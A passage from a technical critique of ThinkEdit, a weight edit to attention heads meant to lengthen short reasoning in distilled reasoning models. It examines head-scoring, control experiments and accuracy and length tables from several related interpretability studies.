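| A | (−3, 1) | (−3, 1) | 1.0 | 0 |
| B | (−3, 1) | (1, 3) | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| C | (0, 0) | (1, 3) | 0 | 3.0 |

Heads A and B rank joint first, even though A behaves the same on long and short traces. The ranking misses head C, which accounts for much of the difference between long and short traces. Sun and colleagues already run the long traces through the model to build the length direction, so computing $d_h$ would take almost no extra work.

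A successful edit would not show that the score had picked the right heads, either. Suppose head A writes −1.0 along the length direction $\hat v$ at every token. Ablating that direction from its output moves the stream by 1.0 toward long reasoning at every token, which is the same as steering with a constant vector. Traces would probably get longer, even though head A did not make some traces shorter than others.

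Sun and colleagues argue that editing weights is more precise than steering because the edit's effect depends on the input. This is true to the extent that a head's output along $\hat v$ varies from token to token, but they don't report how much it varies. The edit also removes the head's output along $\hat v$ in both directions, so a head that averages −1 but ranges from −3 to +1 loses its occasional pushes toward long reasoning too.

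Even $d_h$ would not isolate length, because tokens in the short traces all come early. If a head attends equally to all earlier tokens and the question is 80 tokens long, the question makes up about 62% of the text so far at the 50th token of the trace, and about 7% at the 1,000th. The head therefore writes the question's content about eight times as strongly near the start. It would appear to promote short reasoning even though it only averages over the text. Lin and colleagues built a steering vector from position-matched pieces, and computing head scores from such pieces would remove this problem there too.

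### Effects that pass through later layers

A projection measures only what a head writes directly along $\hat v$. Suppose $\hat v = (0.6,\,0.8)$ and a head writes $(0.8,\,-0.6)$, which is at right angles to $\hat v$ and so scores zero. If a later MLP layer responds to this vector by writing $(-3,\,-4)$, the head has indirectly caused a push of 5 toward short reasoning. A later layer can also cancel what a high-scoring head has written. Sun and colleagues concentrate on heads because attention carries information between tokens. They don't compute the score for MLP layers, where later work by the same group locates most of the control of length.

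Circuit analysis is one way to include indirect effects. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, used it to look for heads that become active when a model learns to reason. They start with a pair of texts, one that opens as a reasoning model would ("Okay, so I have this problem") and one that opens as an ordinary model would ("To determine"). For each connection from a component $u$ to a later component $w$, they compute

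$$\text{score}(u\to w) = \Delta z_u\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} g_k$$

Here $\Delta z_u$ is the change in $u$'s output between the two texts. A metric measures how much the model's predictions change, and each $g_k$ is the gradient of that metric with respect to the input of $w$, at one of $m$ points between the two texts. The gradient passes back through all later layers, so the scores account, at least approximately, for what other components do with a head's output. The connections with the highest scores form the circuit.

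These paired openings are almost the same as the ones that separated long traces from short ones in Lin and colleagues' data, so heads found this way may help select the style that leads to a long trace. However, Park, Jeong and Kang measured only accuracy, not trace length.

### Heads that appear with reasoning training

Park, Jeong and Kang call a head emergent if it is in the trained model's circuit but not the base model's. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's outputs, added many emergent heads, mostly in early and middle layers. About two thirds of the base circuit's heads and all of its MLP layers stayed active. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on written solutions also added many heads, but mostly in middle and late layers, and most of them lasted to the end of training. With GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, fewer heads emerged, and they appeared and disappeared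 as the reward changed. In a small Llama model, the emergent heads were spread over early and middle layers under both kinds of training.

To test whether the emergent heads matter, the researchers zeroed the outputs of five to ten of them in two distilled Qwen models. They did the same with heads specific to the base model's circuit and heads from a circuit for TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

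| Model | Heads switched off | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5B | Emergent | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| 1.5B | Base model | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| 1.5B | TriviaQA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7B | None | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| 7B | Emergent | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| 7B | Base model | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |
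| 7B | TriviaQA | 50.0 | 50.0 | 34.3 | 79.5 |

Switching off emergent heads raised three of the four scores in the 7B model, although the paper describes the effect as consistent degradation. AIME has 30 problems a year, so the smaller model's drop from 30.0% to 26.6% is one problem, and the 7B model's rise from 40.0% to 53.3% is four. Switching off any of the three groups of heads produced a similar rise on AIME 2024, so the unedited 7B model's score was probably low by chance.

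The collapse to zero in the 1.5B model can't be chance. Ten heads are 3% of that model's heads, roughly the share that ThinkEdit edits, and removing the wrong ten breaks the model. ThinkEdit makes a much smaller change, removing only a single direction from each head's output, but any test on so few heads depends heavily on which heads they are.

Park, Jeong and Kang took the attention heads that emerged after 100 steps of GRPO on GSM8K and rescaled their outputs in the base model. Multiplying the outputs by 1.3 raised accuracy on MATH from 56% to 60%. Halving them instead raised MATH accuracy to 63% but lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 13.3% to 3.3%. Because both strengthening and weakening the heads improved MATH accuracy, neither result is good evidence about what those heads do.

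Their comparison of thinking modes is more directly relevant to length. Qwen3-8B can answer with or without a reasoning trace, depending on a setting in the prompt. They found no heads that belonged only to the circuit for thinking, while turning thinking off brought in many additional heads. So in this model, producing a long trace instead of none doesn't seem to require dedicated heads.

The additional heads may be something like short-reasoning heads, since they are active only when the model skips its trace. With thinking off, disabling a subset of them raised accuracy on four of five benchmarks, including GPQA (from 44.9% to 49.4%) and MATH (from 81.4% to 83.6%), and lowered it on AMC from 67.4% to 61.4%. The gains on AIME were only two problems in each year. These scores don't show whether the model also wrote more.

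### Heads that write toward long reasoning

A strongly negative ThinkEdit score means a head writes toward long reasoning even while the model is producing a short trace. Sun and colleagues do not discuss such heads. The constant-output problem applies to them too, so a negative score alone wouldn't show that a head makes traces longer.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) come closest to studying long-reasoning heads in *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time*, which approaches them through reflection. They split traces from DeepSeek's 1.5B Qwen model into steps at blank lines and sorted the steps by keyword, as SEAL does. They called reflection and transition steps "non-linear" and the rest "linear". For each head, they trained a linear probe to distinguish the two kinds of step using the head's activation at the blank line that ends the step.

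Probes on some heads reached more than 85% accuracy. The researchers call the best of these heads cognitive heads and found them mainly in deeper layers, with some in the middle. When they probed randomly chosen tokens instead, accuracy stayed near chance. But a head can attend from the end of a step back to the word "Wait" at its beginning, so high accuracy may only show that the head has detected the keyword.

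The steering results are stronger evidence. After each step, Zhang and colleagues changed the activations $x$ of the top 7% of heads, about 24 of the model's 336:

$$x' = x - \alpha\,v_h$$

where $v_h$ is the head's average activation over non-linear steps. On 100 MATH-500 problems, the unsteered model took 22.8 steps on average, and the number of steps changed with $\alpha$. In one example, a solution of 17 steps shrank to 12 when they suppressed non-linear reasoning and grew to 45 when they amplified it, with the right answer each time. The same treatment of the 7% of heads with the lowest probe accuracy hardly changed the number of steps.

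ThinkEdit lacks a control like this one, which indicates that some heads affect the length of reasoning much more than others. The control is imperfect, however. The best heads are concentrated in deeper layers, so the worst ones probably come disproportionately from early layers, where steering any heads tends to do little. Heads that write very small vectors would also have both poor probes and weak effects.

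The vector $v_h$ has the same weakness as ThinkEdit's score, because it is an average over one kind of step rather than a difference between two kinds. If a head writes nearly the same thing at every step, $v_h$ is nearly equal to $x$, and setting $\alpha=0.5$ halves its whole output. The experiment would then show that turning down these heads shortens reasoning, but not that they carry a signal specific to reflection.

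The full method, CREST, uses the top 10% of heads. It projects each head's vector onto the main directions of variation in its layer, removes the resulting component from the head's activation after every step, and rescales what remains to its original size. CREST did best with the 1.5B model on AMC 2023, where it cut tokens by 37.6% and raised accuracy by 17.5%. The usual AMC 2023 set has 40 problems, so if the gain is in percentage points, it equals seven problems.

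ThinkEdit and CREST both use the distilled 1.5B model, so their heads would be easy to compare. If reflection makes traces long, CREST's heads should have strongly negative ThinkEdit scores. By chance, the 13 heads with the most negative scores would include about one of CREST's 34. An overlap of five or six heads would suggest that the two methods, despite their flaws, had found the same thing.

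### Which controls would test the choice of heads?

Sun and colleagues compare models with 2%, 4% and 8% of heads edited against the original model, both as is and with "Wait" appended to its reasoning. These comparisons can't show whether the choice of heads matters, because the reported results don't include the same edit on other heads. They also don't include a test with a random direction, or one that switches the short-reasoning heads off entirely.

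Random control heads should come from the same layers as the heads under study. *Thought Anchors* (2025) used this design for "receiver heads", which focus attention from later sentences on a few earlier ones and are most common in late layers. It tested 32 MATH problems that DeepSeek's 14B Qwen model solves between 10% and 90% of the time, running each problem 16 times. For each receiver head switched off, the control switched off another head chosen at random from the same layer, when enough other heads were available.

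The unedited model scored 64.1%. Switching off 128 heads made no significant difference, whether they were receiver heads or random ones. With 256 heads off, accuracy fell to 48.8% without the receiver heads and 52.7% without the random ones. The gap between the two groups was clear only at 512 heads, more than a quarter of the model's total, where accuracy was 27.7% without the receiver heads and 37.3% without the random ones (p = 0.02). This gap remained when the researchers left out responses that hit the token limit, so unfinished traces don't explain it.

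ThinkEdit edits 8% of the heads in this same model, or 154 heads, and removes only one direction from each. Applying this edit to random heads would therefore probably do little damage, and a change in trace length would be easy to interpret. However, the confidence interval for the unedited model's accuracy is 56.0% to 72.1%, so the results in *Thought Anchors* don't rule out a moderate loss of accuracy from ablating 128 heads.

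One random set of heads isn't enough for a control, since a few heads can be critical, as the TriviaQA result shows. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) draws five random sets for each number of heads. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) removes heads in ranked order and then in the opposite order, and accuracy falls faster when the heads ranked as more important for reasoning are removed first. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), the probability of the correct answer fell rapidly to zero as the top-ranked heads were removed, but in the control it reached zero only after almost all heads were removed. None of these studies concerns reasoning length, but their designs would apply to it directly.

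These controls are also useful for rankings based on attention patterns. *ATTNPO* (2026) looks for "Key-Focus Heads" that attend to essential reasoning steps and ignore redundant ones while the model writes its final answer. It scores a head by how much attention the answer gives to the tokens of each step. This score measures where a head gets its information, so a head could rank high without affecting the length of the trace.

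A random direction is a weak control for the length edit. In the 14B model's 5,120 dimensions, a typical random direction carries about 1.4% of the size of a head's output, so removing it would do almost nothing. It would therefore prove little if the length edit had a larger effect. A fairer control would be another meaningful direction, such as one for the topic of the question, along which the same heads write about as strongly as they do along the length direction.

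Perhaps the most informative test would apply ThinkEdit's edit to the heads with the most negative scores, matched by layer and by the amount removed. Traces would get shorter under both the account of short- and long-reasoning heads and the simpler account in which the edit acts as a constant push, since the edit would now remove a push toward long reasoning. Telling the two accounts apart would require also choosing heads by $d_h$ and comparing heads like A and B, which have equal scores but only one of which behaves differently on long and short traces. If editing them lengthened reasoning equally, the edit would be a form of steering, and calling the edited heads the source of short reasoning would be misleading.

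## What happens to accuracy when the direction is removed from the weights?

Accuracy rises by 2 to 7 points on grade-school word problems and hardly changes on MATH. Sun and colleagues removed the length direction from the output projections of the attention heads that scored highest for short reasoning, in four models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's outputs. The average gain they report is larger than most of the individual gains because about half of it comes from one small model on one multiple-choice test, where the unedited model sometimes didn't follow the answer format.

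### The edit in two dimensions

With a head's output written as $c = aW$, as before, ThinkEdit replaces the output projection $W$ of each chosen head with

$$W' = W\,(I - \hat v\hat v^{\top})$$

Here $\hat v$ is the unit length direction at the head's own layer, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\hat v\hat v^{\top}$ is the outer product of $\hat v$ with itself, a square matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $\hat v_i\hat v_j$. With $\hat v=(0.6,\,0.8)$,

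$$I - \hat v\hat v^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.64 & -0.48 \\ -0.48 & 0.36 \end{pmatrix}$$

Before the edit, the example head from the previous section writes $(-3,\,1)$, which has a component of −1.0 along $\hat v$. Multiplying by this matrix turns the output into $(-2.4,\,1.8)$, whose component along $\hat v$ is $-1.44+1.44=0$. For any output, the result is

$$c' = c - (c\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v$$

The edit also removes the head's pushes toward long reasoning, even though Sun and colleagues write the formula with the short-reasoning direction, $-\hat v$. The two minus signs cancel in the outer product, so using $\hat v$ would give the same matrix. That matrix turns an output of $(1,\,3)$ into $(-0.8,\,0.6)$. No fixed matrix can remove only the pushes toward short reasoning, because it would have to treat $c$ and $-c$ differently.

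The edit is less destructive than the two-dimensional example suggests. In that example, it flattens a plane onto a line, so different outputs can become identical. A head in the 8-billion-parameter model writes into a 128-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional stream. Unless $\hat v$ lies exactly inside that subspace, different outputs stay different after the edit, and later layers still receive all the information in the head's output, in a slightly altered form.

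### What the edit leaves in place

After 4% of the attention heads in the 8B model are edited, the other 983 heads, the 32 MLP layers and the token embeddings can still write along the length direction $\hat v$. Suppose that at some layer the chosen heads together write −1.0 along $\hat v$, the other heads −0.5 and the MLP −2.0. The edit removes the chosen heads' contribution, which raises the total from −3.5 to −2.5. The residual stream still has a component along $\hat v$ that later layers can use.

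An edited head can also still push toward short reasoning along a later layer's length direction, because each layer has its own and the edit removes only one. Suppose the length direction a few layers later is $(0.8,\,0.6)$, which is 16 degrees from the removed direction, $(0.6,\,0.8)$. The head's original output, $(-3,\,1)$, has a component of −1.8 along this later direction. The edited output, $(-2.4,\,1.8)$, has a component of −0.84, so almost half of the push remains.

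### How it differs from steering

Ablation is steering with a strength that varies with the activation. Ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token, while the edit adds $-(c\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v$, whose size and sign depend on the head's original output $c$. *Centered Ablation* (2026) derives a similar relation for a model's last layer, where ablation changes the output scores by a fixed vector times a number that depends on the activation, apart from an overall rescaling.

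In ThinkEdit, a head's score is the average of $-c\cdot\hat v$ over the short traces, so editing that head pushes those traces toward long reasoning by an average amount equal to its score. One could therefore build a steering vector of the same average strength by summing the scores of the edited heads in each layer and multiplying $\hat v$ by the total. If this vector raised accuracy as much as the edit does, the edit's dependence on the input, which Sun and colleagues count as its advantage, would not matter.

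In the three models built on Qwen2.5, part of the dose is the same at every token. Qwen2.5 adds a learned bias to the value vectors that each attention head averages. Attention weights sum to 1, so the bias passes through the average unchanged and the head writes the same vector for it at every token. Removing that vector's component along $\hat v$ is therefore constant steering. Anyone with the weights could calculate how much of each head's score comes from the bias. The fourth model, a Llama model, has no such bias.

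### Accuracy on five test sets

Sun and colleagues tested the edited models on GSM8K, elementary mathematics from MMLU, all 437 level-1 and 1,324 level-5 problems in the MATH test set, and MATH-500. They capped each reasoning trace at 16,384 tokens and averaged the scores over ten runs of each test set. They left the common instruction "Please reason step by step" out of the prompts to measure how the models reason by default. That choice probably makes short traces more common, so the edit may help less when a user's prompt asks for steps.

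The table gives accuracy in percent before and after editing 4% of the heads.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU elementary | MATH level 1 | MATH level 5 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 79.15 → 84.56 | 68.52 → 90.66 | 93.00 → 93.66 | 75.48 → 75.05 | 82.22 → 82.24 |
| Llama 8B | 82.26 → 89.44 | 96.01 → 96.19 | 93.46 → 94.44 | 85.49 → 86.49 | 87.26 → 88.06 |
| Qwen 14B | 90.80 → 93.78 | 95.08 → 96.56 | 96.32 → 96.36 | 90.25 → 91.03 | 91.48 → 91.92 |
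| Qwen 32B | 92.97 → 95.25 | 95.93 → 98.02 | 96.41 → 96.02 | 91.27 → 91.31 | 91.62 → 91.60 |

The GSM8K gains, which range from 2.3 to 7.2 points, are far too large to be sampling noise. If the spreads the paper lists beside its scores are standard deviations over the ten runs, the standard error of a GSM8K difference is at most about 0.4 points. The 8B model's gain means it solved about 95 more of the 1,319 problems.

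Accuracy rose by fewer points in the larger models, but those models had fewer errors to remove. The edit eliminated 26% of the GSM8K errors in the 1.5B model, 40% in the 8B model, and 32% in both the 14B and the 32B model, so by this measure the effect does not shrink with model size.

However, the unedited models' scores on GSM8K are strangely low. The 8B model got 82.3% of these grade-school problems right, but 85.5% of the hardest problems in MATH. The 14B model did about equally well on both. A model that can solve competition problems has the arithmetic and reading skills for most of GSM8K, so something other than ability must be lowering the GSM8K scores. That fits Sun and colleagues' diagnosis that these models answer some easy questions too hastily. It also means the edit mostly recovers performance the models should already have had.

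### The gains fall where traces were short

Accuracy rose most where the model's traces were short before the edit. In seven of the 20 combinations of model and test set, the unedited model's traces averaged under 800 tokens, and accuracy rose by at least 1.5 points in all seven. In the other 13, the traces averaged over 1,400 tokens, and no gain exceeded 1.0 point.

Length and difficulty mostly go together in these tests, so this pattern alone doesn't show that length matters. One pair of results partly separates them. On the same MMLU questions, the 8B and 32B models started with almost the same accuracy, 96.0% and 95.9%, so they had about equal room to improve. The 8B model, which already wrote about 1,490 tokens per question, gained 0.2 points, while the 32B model, which wrote about 170, gained 2.1. However, the two models come from different families, and one pair of models is weak evidence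 for a general rule.

The edit may also help most on grade-school problems because the length direction and the head scores both come from responses to GSM8K training problems. The test problems are different, but the edit is still fitted to the way these models write about grade-school problems. Recomputing the direction and the head scores from MATH traces, then repeating the tests, would show how much of the difference between GSM8K and MATH comes from using GSM8K responses.

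### What is in the average

Across the three smaller models and five test sets, the 15 differences in accuracy at 4% of heads average 2.91 points. A few large gains raise this average, and the median is 0.80.

The largest gain by far is the 1.5B model's 22.14 points on MMLU, which makes up 51% of the total. Sun and colleagues read the responses and found that the unedited model sometimes gave its answer directly instead of picking one of the multiple-choice options, and that the edited model followed the instructions more reliably. They suggest, perhaps rightly, that the edit may improve instruction-following as well as reasoning. But working out the correct number and failing to name the option is not a failure of mathematical reasoning, so this gain can't all count as better reasoning. Regrading the unedited model's responses to accept a correct value without its letter would show how much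 of the gain remains.

Without that one result, the average is 1.54 points. The three GSM8K gains average 5.19, and the nine MATH results average 0.48.

Even 0.48 is probably not just noise. Under the same assumption about the listed spreads, its standard error is about 0.11. Four of the nine MATH differences are more than two standard errors above zero, and none is more than two below. The nine results overlap, though, because MATH-500 comes from the same test set as the level-1 and level-5 problems, and about a third of its problems should also be in those two sets. On the 1,324 level-5 problems, the 14B model gained about 10 correct answers and the 1.5B model lost about 6.

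### Which version of the numbers

The reported accuracy gains differ between versions of the paper. The early version reports gains of 2.43 points overall and 5.44 points on responses with short reasoning after editing 2% of heads. The abstract that Sun and colleagues published at EMNLP reports gains of 3.34 points overall and 6.39 points on those responses after editing about 4% of heads.

Three of these four gains follow from the paper's table of results at different edit rates. The overall gain averages 2.43 at 2% of heads, and the gain on the shortest 5% of responses averages 5.44 at 2% of heads and 6.39 at 4%. The overall figure of 3.34 doesn't match the table, which gives 2.91 at 4% of heads and 3.08 at 8%. The 15 differences behind the 4% average would have to total 6.4 points more to reach 3.34. The discrepancy might come from new runs or an averaging error, and it matters less than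 the MMLU result, which dominates every version of the average.

Short-reasoning accuracy rose by 6.39% on average, and some models gained much more on some tests, though Sun and colleagues write "up to" 6.39% on their project page. ThinkEdit did not improve the 1.5B model on MATH level 5 at any of the three edit rates, though they also write there that it improves the models across all benchmarks.

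### Editing more heads

Removing the direction from 8% of heads instead of 2% increases the gains on the easy tests but not on MATH. The table gives average gains in points for the 1.5B, 8B and 14B models.

| Heads edited | GSM8K | MMLU elementary | MATH (all three sets) | All 15 results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.53 | 6.41 | 0.41 | 2.43 |
| 4% | 5.19 | 7.93 | 0.48 | 2.91 |
| 8% | 5.69 | 8.60 | 0.37 | 3.08 |

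On GSM8K, editing the top-ranked 2% of heads produces 80% of the accuracy gain from editing 8%. This could be because the ranking puts the most important heads first. It could also be because the edit can fix only a limited set of hasty mistakes and a modest edit fixes most of them, in which case the order of the heads might hardly matter.

Editing more heads changes two things at once, the size of the push and which heads deliver it. A scaled version of the edit would change only the size:

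$$W' = W\,(I - s\,\hat v\hat v^{\top})$$

*Centered Ablation* uses the same scaling for ablating activations. Setting $s=1$ gives ThinkEdit. Setting $s=2$ reverses the component's sign, so the example head's $(-3,\,1)$ becomes $(-1.8,\,2.6)$, which has the same size and pushes by 1.0 toward long reasoning. If accuracy on GSM8K kept rising from $s=1$ to $s=2$ with the same heads, there would be nothing special about setting the component to zero.

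The clearest sign that the edit can reduce accuracy comes from the 32B model. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the edit doesn't improve this model's overall accuracy on the MATH sets. On level 1, accuracy falls steadily as they edit more heads, from 96.41% in the unedited model to 96.27% at 2%, 96.02% at 4% and 95.31% at 8%. The total drop of 1.1 points is about six standard errors if the listed spreads are standard deviations. The 14B model shows a weaker version of this pattern, with level-1 accuracy of 96.50% at 2% of heads and 96.09% at 8%. Both models already solve nearly all of these easy problems, so the edit has few errors to correct but can still introduce new ones.

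On GSM8K and MMLU, the 32B model gained slightly more accuracy at an edit rate of 8% than at 4%. The best rate therefore depends on the kind of question, even for a single model.

### Removing the direction from the whole model

Deleting the direction from the whole model through the weights, a much stronger intervention than ThinkEdit, means editing every matrix that writes to the residual stream. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) includes a short proof that this is equivalent to ablating activations. Let $x$ be the stream before some component writes to it and let $Wt$ be what the component adds (vectors are columns here, so the matrix comes first). Ablating the direction from the new stream gives

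$$(I-\hat v\hat v^{\top})(x + Wt) = x + (I-\hat v\hat v^{\top})\,Wt \qquad \text{if } \hat v\cdot x = 0$$

The right-hand side is the stream that the model would compute with edited weights. The condition $\hat v\cdot x=0$ holds only if the same direction has been removed from every earlier component, starting with the token embedding. In a 32-layer model, this means editing 65 matrices: 32 attention output projections, 32 MLP output matrices and the embedding. ThinkEdit edits 41 heads in the 8B model, which together make up little more than one attention output projection. The equivalence also requires one direction for the whole model, but ThinkEdit uses a different one at each layer.

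*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) tested removal across a whole model for an unwanted behaviour unrelated to reasoning length, which it calls derailing. The study found a direction at layer 40 of an 80-layer model and removed it from the activations at all 80 layers, because later layers could restore the component if it were removed at only one. Derailing fell from 21 of 50 test items to 9, and from 23 of 50 to 5 when the two halves of the data swapped roles. Every item that changed went from derailing to not derailing. Removing a random direction left the counts at 19 and 23. The direction therefore accounts for most of this behaviour but not all of it.

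The nearest equivalent for reasoning length is Huang and colleagues' Manifold Steering, whose repeated partial ablation comes fairly close to removing a direction from the whole stream. It shortened responses, while removing a length direction from selected heads is supposed to lengthen short ones. The two studies use different directions, but their results could disagree even if the directions were identical. If the whole stream leans toward long reasoning, setting its value along the direction to zero shifts it toward short reasoning, as in the earlier toy model of ablation. ThinkEdit picks heads that lean toward short reasoning, so zeroing their output along the direction shifts the stream toward long reasoning. The effect of ablating a length direction therefore can't be predicted without knowing which parts of the model are ablated and what they were writing along it. Replacing each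 part's output along $\hat v$ with its average over many traces, instead of with zero, would avoid an overall shift in either direction and test whether the variation along $\hat v$ matters.

Removing a direction from the whole stream also has a side effect that ThinkEdit largely escapes. *Centered Ablation* gives the size of an activation after ablation as

$$\lVert h'\rVert^2 = \lVert h\rVert^2\,\bigl(1 - s(2-s)\,\kappa^2\bigr)$$

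where $\kappa$ is the cosine between the activation and the direction. If $\kappa=0.6$, full ablation leaves an activation of 80% of its original size. Layer normalisation then scales it back up, which makes everything else in it 25% larger. Removing a random direction would hardly change the size, so it can't serve as a control for this effect. If removing the length direction from the whole model lowered accuracy, a good part of the loss might come from this rescaling and have nothing to do with length.

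### Attempts to repeat the result

Other researchers have taken up the length direction more readily than the weight edit. An unofficial extension of Sun and colleagues' code adds support for a newer model, Qwen3-1.7B, and for another collection of GSM8K problems. It can generate responses, extract the direction and steer with it, but it doesn't edit the weights. *S3-CoT* (2026) looks for a length direction, mainly on GSM8K, in two ordinary language models (Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B) and two reasoning models (DeepSeek's distilled 7B model and a 4B thinking model from the Qwen3 family). It steers each model along this direction to produce shorter chains of thought, which are then used as training examples. Both projects study whether a direction can steer length, so neither tests ThinkEdit's claim that removing it from a few heads improves accuracy.

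Repeating the edit on models from another developer would be especially informative, because all four models that Sun and colleagues edited learned to reason from R1's outputs. The gains are concentrated on questions where these models write very little. A reasoning model that already writes several hundred tokens on a grade-school problem might have no hasty answers for the edit to correct. On MMLU, the 8B model wrote long traces and gained only 0.2 points, which suggests that such a model would gain little.

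## Does accuracy change because the reasoning gets longer?

Longer reasoning probably explains part of ThinkEdit's accuracy gain on grade-school problems, but it can't explain all of it. In one model, ThinkEdit and a much cruder method of lengthening the reasoning produced the same average length on GSM8K, but accuracy was 2.2 points higher with ThinkEdit. Comparisons of long and short answers to the same question suggest that extra tokens help these models mainly when the models use them to check their work.

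### How inaccurate are the shortest traces?

Sun and colleagues plotted the unedited models' accuracy on all responses with reasoning traces up to a given length. When that length was short, accuracy on GSM8K and MATH level 5 was well below the overall average, and they reported a drop of about 20% on level 5.

Their tables show more mixed results. They list the accuracy of the shortest 5%, 10% and 20% of responses for three models on five test sets. The shortest 5% are less accurate than the model's responses overall in only 6 of the 15 combinations. On GSM8K, they are more accurate in all three models, by 5.5 to 9.3 points.

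Each of these groups contains the smaller ones, so subtraction gives the accuracy of separate slices, in percent:

| Test set and model | Shortest 5% | Next 5% | Next 10% | Other 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 88.5 | 86.5 | 82.6 | 77.7 |
| GSM8K, 8B | 88.9 | 85.5 | 84.5 | 81.4 |
| GSM8K, 14B | 96.3 | 95.0 | 90.2 | 90.3 |
| MATH level 5, 1.5B | 91.5 | 98.5 | 96.4 | 70.4 |
| MATH level 5, 8B | 78.6 | 98.9 | 98.0 | 83.5 |
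| MATH level 5, 14B | 89.4 | 99.2 | 98.2 | 88.8 |

On MATH level 5, the 8B model's accuracy does dip for short traces, but only for the shortest 5%. These average 618 tokens and lead to the right answer 79% of the time, while the next 5% average about 1,090 tokens and are right 99% of the time. This agrees with the plot, where accuracy starts low, climbs, and declines once traces exceed about 2,000 tokens. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) reports a similar rise and fall for DeepSeek's 7B Qwen model on MATH-500. Accuracy peaks at 91.1% in the third-shortest tenth of responses and falls to 24.4% in the longest tenth, though harder problems must account for much of that fall.

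On GSM8K, accuracy is highest in the shortest slice. The table and the plot are consistent only if accuracy falls somewhere above the shortest fifth of traces and recovers in the longest ones. The two styles of reasoning that Lin and colleagues found would produce this pattern. Terse traces would get longer and less accurate as questions get harder, and traces in the longer style would then be more accurate.

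These slices also limit how much ThinkEdit could gain by correcting hasty answers. If the edit corrected every mistake in the shortest 5% of the 8B model's level-5 traces, overall accuracy would rise by 1.1 points. Editing 4% of heads raised it by 1.0. On GSM8K, correcting every mistake in the shortest fifth would add 2.8 points, but the model gained 7.2, so at least 4.4 points must have come from questions whose traces were not in that fifth.

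### Longer on easy problems, shorter on some hard ones

Across the three smaller models and all five test sets, editing 4% of heads reduced average reasoning length by 0.27%. This sounds as if the edit hardly affects length, but the figure comes from adding up token counts, so the long traces on MATH dominate it. The changes for each test set are much larger:

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU elementary | MATH level 1 | MATH level 5 | MATH-500 |
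|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | +47% | +49% | −6% | −13% | −10% |
| Llama 8B | +55% | +2% | +5% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 14B | +52% | +58% | +4% | −1% | −1% |
| Qwen 32B | +46% | +70% | +2% | −7% | −5% |

Traces grew by at least 46% in the seven combinations that started with short traces and gained the most accuracy. In the other 13, length changed by between −13% and +5%. This pattern across test sets is what one would expect if longer reasoning caused the gains.

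The 1.5B model's results on level 5 fit that account less well. Its traces shrank by 838 tokens on average, but its accuracy barely changed. At least in this model, hundreds of tokens per problem seem to have contributed little to accuracy.

Nearly all the length that ThinkEdit adds is in the longest four fifths of traces, although Sun and colleagues describe it as selectively extending short ones. The shortest fifth of the 8B model's GSM8K traces grew from an average of 97 tokens to 165, which accounts for only 4% of the 330-token rise in the model's overall average. The share is even smaller in the 1.5B and 14B models. One explanation is that on many questions the edit makes the model switch from its terse style to its long one, which would add several hundred tokens at once.

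### Equal length, unequal accuracy

Sun and colleagues also tested a simple way to lengthen reasoning without changing weights. When a trace ended in under 500 tokens, they appended "Wait" and let the model continue. The table compares this with editing 2% of heads, which gives reasoning lengths closer to those from appending "Wait" than editing 4% does. Each cell shows accuracy and average reasoning length on GSM8K.

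| Model | Unedited | With "Wait" | 2% of heads edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 79.2%, 768 tokens | 79.8%, 847 tokens | 83.3%, 913 tokens |
| Llama 8B | 82.3%, 597 tokens | 84.3%, 670 tokens | 89.0%, 850 tokens |
| Qwen 14B | 90.8%, 355 tokens | 91.3%, 447 tokens | 93.5%, 480 tokens |
| Qwen 32B | 93.0%, 306 tokens | 92.7%, 406 tokens | 94.9%, 405 tokens |

In the 32B model, both methods added about 99 tokens, but accuracy rose by 1.9 points with the edit and fell slightly with "Wait". This gap of 2.2 points is about ten times its standard error if, as before, the listed spreads are standard deviations. In the 14B model, "Wait" added 93 tokens and raised accuracy by 0.5 points, while the edit added 125 tokens and raised it by 2.7 points.

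The 8B model is an exception. Its accuracy rose by 2.8 points per 100 added tokens with "Wait" and by 2.7 with the edit. If accuracy rises in proportion to length, the two methods were about equally effective per token, and the edit just added more tokens.

In all four models, however, the shortest 5% of GSM8K traces were longer and less accurate with "Wait" than with the edit. For the 8B model, they averaged 132 tokens and 88.2% accuracy with "Wait", compared with 93 tokens and 97.1% with the edit.

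The comparison rules out that just any additional tokens would have helped as much. It doesn't rule out that ordinary longer reasoning would have, because "Wait" is added only after the model has finished a solution. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that appending "Wait" leaves most answers unchanged and makes some switch back and forth. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found that prompting models to "Wait & think" raises accuracy at first and then lowers it. The paper attributes the early gains largely to more varied answers, which can make a correct answer more likely even if the reasoning is no better.

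A better baseline would lengthen the trace from the start. Lin and colleagues shortened responses by forcing the model to open with "To", so forcing the unedited models to open with "Okay" should lengthen many of their responses. If, at the same average length, this raised accuracy on GSM8K as much as ThinkEdit does, the edit's main effect would be to select the longer style.

### Answer format on MMLU

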